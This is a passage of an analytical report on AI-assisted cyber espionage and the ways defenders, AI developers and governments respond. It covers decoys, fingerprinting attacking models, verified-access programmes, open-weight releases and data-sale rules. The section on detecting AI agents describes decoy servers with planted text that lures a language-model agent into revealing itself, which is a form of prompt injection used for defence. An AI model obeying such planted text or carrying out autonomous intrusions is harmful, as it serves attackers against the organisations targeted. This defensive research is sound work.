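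Participants were told that they already had a foothold in the network, so the study tested discovery, not reconnaissance. It therefore supports putting decoys inside a network, where they would matter more if intruders did more of their learning after entry. The study had no live defenders, and participants lost nothing by setting off an alarm, which may have made them less cautious than real intruders. A smaller body of work supports the general finding. *The Moonraker Study*, a controlled experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception on individual machines was effective at preventing participants from completing a data theft task.

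These results may not fully apply to AI agents. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that testers who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. An agent may not react to suspicion in the same way, and its operator loses little when it wastes effort. But a tool that searches a network exhaustively is likely to touch a decoy, which can alert defenders even if it doesn't confuse the attacker.

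### Detecting AI agents

Palisade Research designed its decoy servers to find out how many attackers were AI agents. The servers displayed text that an ordinary automated program would ignore but a language model might follow, and the researchers, Reworr and Volkov, used response speed to help distinguish AI from people. Of the 8.1 million attempts, they identified eight as possible AI agents. They thought at least one of the eight was probably a person because the responses were slow.

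The servers could detect only agents acting on their own, so the count leaves out people who used AI for help. Reworr and Volkov also note that it excludes attackers who target better-protected or government systems. They published the figures in January 2025, well before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026, so they are a historical baseline rather than an estimate of current use.

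More recent research has tried to identify which AI system is attacking. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that picked the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, the researchers identified which of four agent frameworks was in use in 92% of runs. Models told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing.

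This could help investigators link attacks that use the same software. It can't identify the people behind them, and a result from 15 known models doesn't show how well the method would work on others. Pasquini and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models to resist the kind of planted instructions that earlier decoys relied on, so Palisade's approach may miss more agents now than it did in 2024.

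Other researchers want to keep AI attackers occupied as well as detect them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes decoys that lure these attackers into an isolated imitation of a system. *Honeyval* (2026) offers a way to compare such ideas. It sets AI hacking agents against decoy web services run by a language model and lets the agents leave if they think they have detected a decoy.

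### What the agencies advise, and who can follow it

Official advice in late 2026 made familiar measures more urgent but changed them little. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published a long guide to remediation (fixing weaknesses and repairing damage) for organisations facing Artex and similar tools. CISA's alert a month later refers defenders to that guide and to warnings from the FBI, Microsoft, the NCSC and Canada's cyber security agency. By the beginning of December, three of the Five Eyes countries had warned organisations about these tools.

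CISA had by then responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It says that the tools let intruders attack more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. If that is right, defences that closed those weaknesses before should still work, but any weakness left open is more likely to be exploited.

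In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC made the stronger claim, reported by Martin, that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. This is plausible, since the attackers were using no new kinds of weakness, but the agency gave no count and probably knows less about stealthy intrusions.

The main objection is that many organisations can't follow the advice quickly enough. A hospital may depend on equipment that its maker no longer updates, and a small council may have only one person to install every fix. The NCSC partly accepts this. In *Cyber chief* (2026), it warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI finding and exploiting longstanding weaknesses, and called for urgent investment. Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that operators of critical infrastructure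 need to invest much more and use the help already available.

Good practice may be able to prevent nearly all of these attacks, even if thousands of organisations are years away from achieving it. For an organisation that is short of staff, the best place to start is probably with measures that keep working when no staff are on duty. For example, a server taken off the internet doesn't need patching within hours, and phishing-resistant sign-in works overnight. Measures that depend on a quick human decision will help such an organisation much less.

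### Mapping one's own exposure

Defenders can also use automation to study their own networks. If Joyce was right that his unit succeeded by knowing networks better than the people who set them up, giving defenders an accurate map should remove some of that advantage. MITRE recommends that organisations monitor their own attack surface with public search engines such as Shodan and Censys, and scan their systems for weaknesses from outside.

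Those tools mostly produce lists. AI can help interpret the lists, for example by working out who is responsible for a machine and whether a weakness leads to anything important.

Defenders who use AI to map their own organisation have advantages over intruders. They study only one organisation, they don't need to hide, and they can check what the AI reports against internal records or by asking a colleague. If the AI invents a server, the defender loses a few minutes. Defenders have to protect the finished map, however, because it would be valuable to anyone planning an intrusion.

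Finding weaknesses helps only if somebody fixes them. Suppose an organisation can fix 30 weaknesses a month and an AI scan finds 300. Fixing them in random order would take ten months, and the average weakness would stay open for about five. If the AI can pick out the 15 that lead to important systems, the organisation can fix those in about two weeks. Good prioritisation may therefore help an organisation with a long backlog more than finding additional weaknesses would.

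The best evidence that AI helps defenders find weaknesses is the rise in reported vulnerabilities described in Epoch AI's review. That evidence mostly concerns software makers searching their own code rather than organisations mapping their networks. No published trial appears to show whether organisations that use AI to map their exposure suffer fewer intrusions.

The NCSC wants to go further, with "red" agents that look for an organisation's weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks in real time, according to the news site Futurescot. But Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. That concern applies more to blue agents, because their mistakes could shut down a system that people are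 using, while a red agent's mistake adds a false entry to a list that a person will check.

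## What can AI developers and governments do?

An organisation can do little about the research spies do on it outside its network. AI developers can sometimes see that research on their own services, and governments can restrict the sale of some of the information it uses. Both have trouble telling a spy's research from anyone else's.

### Why research is hard to police

A journalist investigating a defence company might ask an AI model who runs the company's export business, which suppliers it uses and where its executives used to work. A salesperson, a job applicant, a security tester hired by the company or a spy might ask the same questions. The answers usually come from public web pages.

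OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar problem with technical work. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith. These requests are at least clearly about security, while questions about a company's staff usually aren't.

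Spies are also rare among customers who research companies. Suppose a million customers do this in a month and 100 of them are spies. A detector that catches 90% of the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 spies and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 100 flagged customers would be a spy, so a developer that banned them all would mostly ban people doing their jobs.

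### Monitoring and bans

Developers can get better evidence from what an account does over time. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its study through automated checks and human investigations. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is also developing ways to detect users who set up AI to run a whole operation, as GTG-1002 did. One method is to look for long sequences of steps that the AI carries out by itself.

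An agent probing 30 organisations should be easier to detect from these signals than a person asking a few questions about one ministry. An account that researches a ministry's staff and later asks for malicious software is also easier to judge than one that stops after the research. A ban at that point can interrupt the next stage of the intrusion, but the user keeps the research.

No developer appears to have published how many banned users return with new accounts or move to another company's model, so it is hard to say how long a ban disrupts a state-sponsored group. Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy. A reporter or lawyer, for example, may have good reasons not to want an AI company examining their questions about a confidential investigation.

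### Refusals and verified access

Automatic refusal is most useful for requests that have few legitimate uses. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models block requests for help with activities such as ransomware or mass data theft as they come in. Anthropic uses a programme for verified security professionals to handle riskier work that both attackers and defenders do.

OpenAI began piloting a similar programme in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Verified users would face fewer refusals, and those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that by November there were two levels of access, one for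 defensive tasks such as investigating incidents and another that also supports simulated attacks. Google was giving vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access. Anyone can use the company's general models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but safeguards may interrupt work such as analysing malicious software. Applicants for fuller access must prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Most must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse.

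Verified access can be valuable to defenders. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. Attackers would value the same ability, which is a good reason to check who gets it.

The checks also exclude some legitimate researchers. Individuals can join only one of Anthropic's three tiers, and testers who want to run the model on a customer's systems need separate approval. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the top tier. OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't think it was practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective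 criteria. But OpenAI still has to set those criteria, and an independent researcher may find them harder to meet than a large company would.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

These programmes mostly deal with code, malicious software and simulated attacks, and would do little to stop someone researching an organisation's staff. Extending them to such research would require salespeople and students to prove their identity before looking up a company. That seems a heavy burden to impose to catch a few spies, who could use a search engine instead.

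### Project Glasswing

A developer can also keep a whole model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised to donate $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. The independent developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

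By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Checking flaws, reporting them and getting fixes installed now took longer than finding them.

Glasswing gives defenders time to remove weaknesses before intruders can look for them with a comparable model. It doesn't make passive research harder, because intruders can study a ministry's staff with much weaker models. It also doesn't help an organisation that fails to install available fixes.

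The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing was growing to about 200 organisations. Anthropic wanted to release such a model more widely, but wrote that it had not developed strong enough safeguards and knew of no one else who had.

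On 12 June, the US government imposed a much blunter restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. The company couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

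For nearly three weeks, defenders in allied countries had no access to tools that some of them had built into their work. The government had published no criteria for its decision, so defenders could not have planned for it. There is no public evidence on whether the restriction prevented any intrusions.

### Open-weight models

Monitoring, bans and verified access depend on the customer sending requests to the developer's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines sends the developer nothing, so the developer has no log to check and no account to close. The news site Forkast notes that people can copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of files and run them on machines with no outside connection. A model of that size needs expensive hardware, which is less of an obstacle for a government than for a hobbyist.

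Many people pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them. That company could monitor its customers as Anthropic does, if it chose to or a government required it, so the real gap in monitoring is models that people run themselves.

The model's own safeguards are still included in the released files, but NIST reported that Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests. A developer's best opportunity to limit misuse is therefore before release. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks that the model practised later. It removed both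 and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot tested versions of its model trained with and without the material on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
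| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But before the removal, the model had outscored Kimi K3 by 57 percentage points, and Moonshot lost only about a sixth of that lead. The released model is still far better at exploiting flaws than the one it replaced.

The results look better against Moonshot's stated aim. According to Maier, the company didn't want an open-weight model to advance what AI can do in this area, and said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also put Kimi K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open-weight model, which it would otherwise have beaten. But all these scores come from Moonshot's own test, which outsiders can't check.

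The removal probably had little effect on reconnaissance. The test gave the model a program's source code and a hint about the flaw, so it didn't measure whether the model could find a target or learn about one. A model uses general reading ability to work out from a company's website who approves its payments, and Moonshot had no reason to remove that ability. The removal makes the model less useful to defenders as well as attackers. Defenders may want to use it to check old software that rarely gets a security review, and Moonshot itself argued that open models are useful for this.

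Anyone can now download the model files from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. If testers later find that the model is more dangerous than Moonshot thought, it can take down the page but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Copies of Artex likewise kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code.

Governments could try to ban such releases, but Woodward and Rogoyski point to the US export restrictions of the 1990s, which treated strong encryption like a weapon. Knowledge of it spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. A ban would also affect lawful research on sensitive data, such as the phishing study at TU Braunschweig, which relied on open-weight models.

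### Sharing information and issuing alerts

If an AI company bans an account for planning an intrusion and finds a list of a ministry's employees in the account's history, the company can warn the ministry before the intruder tries to get in. This may be one of the few ways a target can learn about passive research in time.

Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic continually shares technical indicators, intruders' methods and the results of investigations with partners in government and industry. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how often this sharing has warned an organisation during reconnaissance or prevented an intrusion.

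A mistaken warning could do harm. If a company mistakes a journalist for a spy and passes on their questions, it may alert a ministry that the journalist is investigating it. Sharing the internet addresses and malicious files used in confirmed attacks carries less of this risk, but it gives less warning because most of those traces appear only after reconnaissance.

Public alerts place no restrictions on research and reach organisations that have no partnership with an AI company. But they can come too late for the first victims. The FBI's Artex alert came more than two weeks after the Vapor Panda activity that CrowdStrike described. Alerts are more useful against tools that many groups go on to use, as happened with Artex. A particular organisation can't learn from them that somebody is studying it.

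### Limits on selling personal data

Governments can also make some of the information harder to buy. The United States has two main measures against selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries: a 2024 statute and a 2025 Justice Department rule.

| | 2024 statute | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act | Data Security Program |
| Enforced by | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Justice Department |
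| Countries covered | China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
| Main restriction | Data brokers may not provide sensitive personal data to these countries or entities they control | Bans some transactions, including data brokerage, and sets conditions on jobs, supplier contracts and investments that give access to data |
| Status in 2026 | In force, with FTC warnings to 13 brokers in February | In force since April 2025, with all duties in effect since October 2025 |

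The statute covers health, financial, genetic and location data, among other kinds, according to Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations* (2026). The FTC's warning letters concerned products that revealed whether people served in the armed forces, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) reports. That information would help a foreign government choose whom to approach. But the letters were only warnings, and the FTC didn't name the companies.

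The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists espionage among the threats behind the 2025 rule. The rule mostly applies to bulk data, with thresholds that vary by data type. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) explains that there is no minimum for personal data linked to current or former US government employees, or for precise location data from certain sensitive areas. This matters for targeted intrusions because a state-sponsored group may want data on only a few dozen officials.

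Breaking the rule can carry a civil fine of $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. Anderson and colleagues, who advise companies on such rules, called enforcement "active" in August 2026, but the cases they describe are private lawsuits, which use alleged violations of the rule to support claims under an older law on intercepting communications. In June, a court allowed one to proceed.

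The two measures have an advantage over monitoring AI users because they depend on who receives the data rather than why someone asked for it. A journalist in Chicago, for example, can keep researching a defence company without having to prove their motives.

They do make other legitimate work harder. The rule applies even to data without names, and a genetic dataset can count as bulk with as few as 100 Americans in it. A medical researcher may therefore need an exemption or authorisation before sharing one with a colleague in China. Companies that give people covered by the rule access to data, where permitted, must pay for an annual independent audit and keep records for at least ten years.

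The rules also leave most reconnaissance unaffected. They protect Americans, so they would not have covered the Ukrainian officials whose hotel records GTG-20006 used. The group also stole those records rather than buying them. The rules do not stop anyone from reading job titles on an organisation's website either. No published study appears to have tested whether the rules have made reconnaissance harder. Any effect would probably be slow to appear, because a government that bought data before the restrictions still has it, and that data becomes less useful only as people move house or change jobs.
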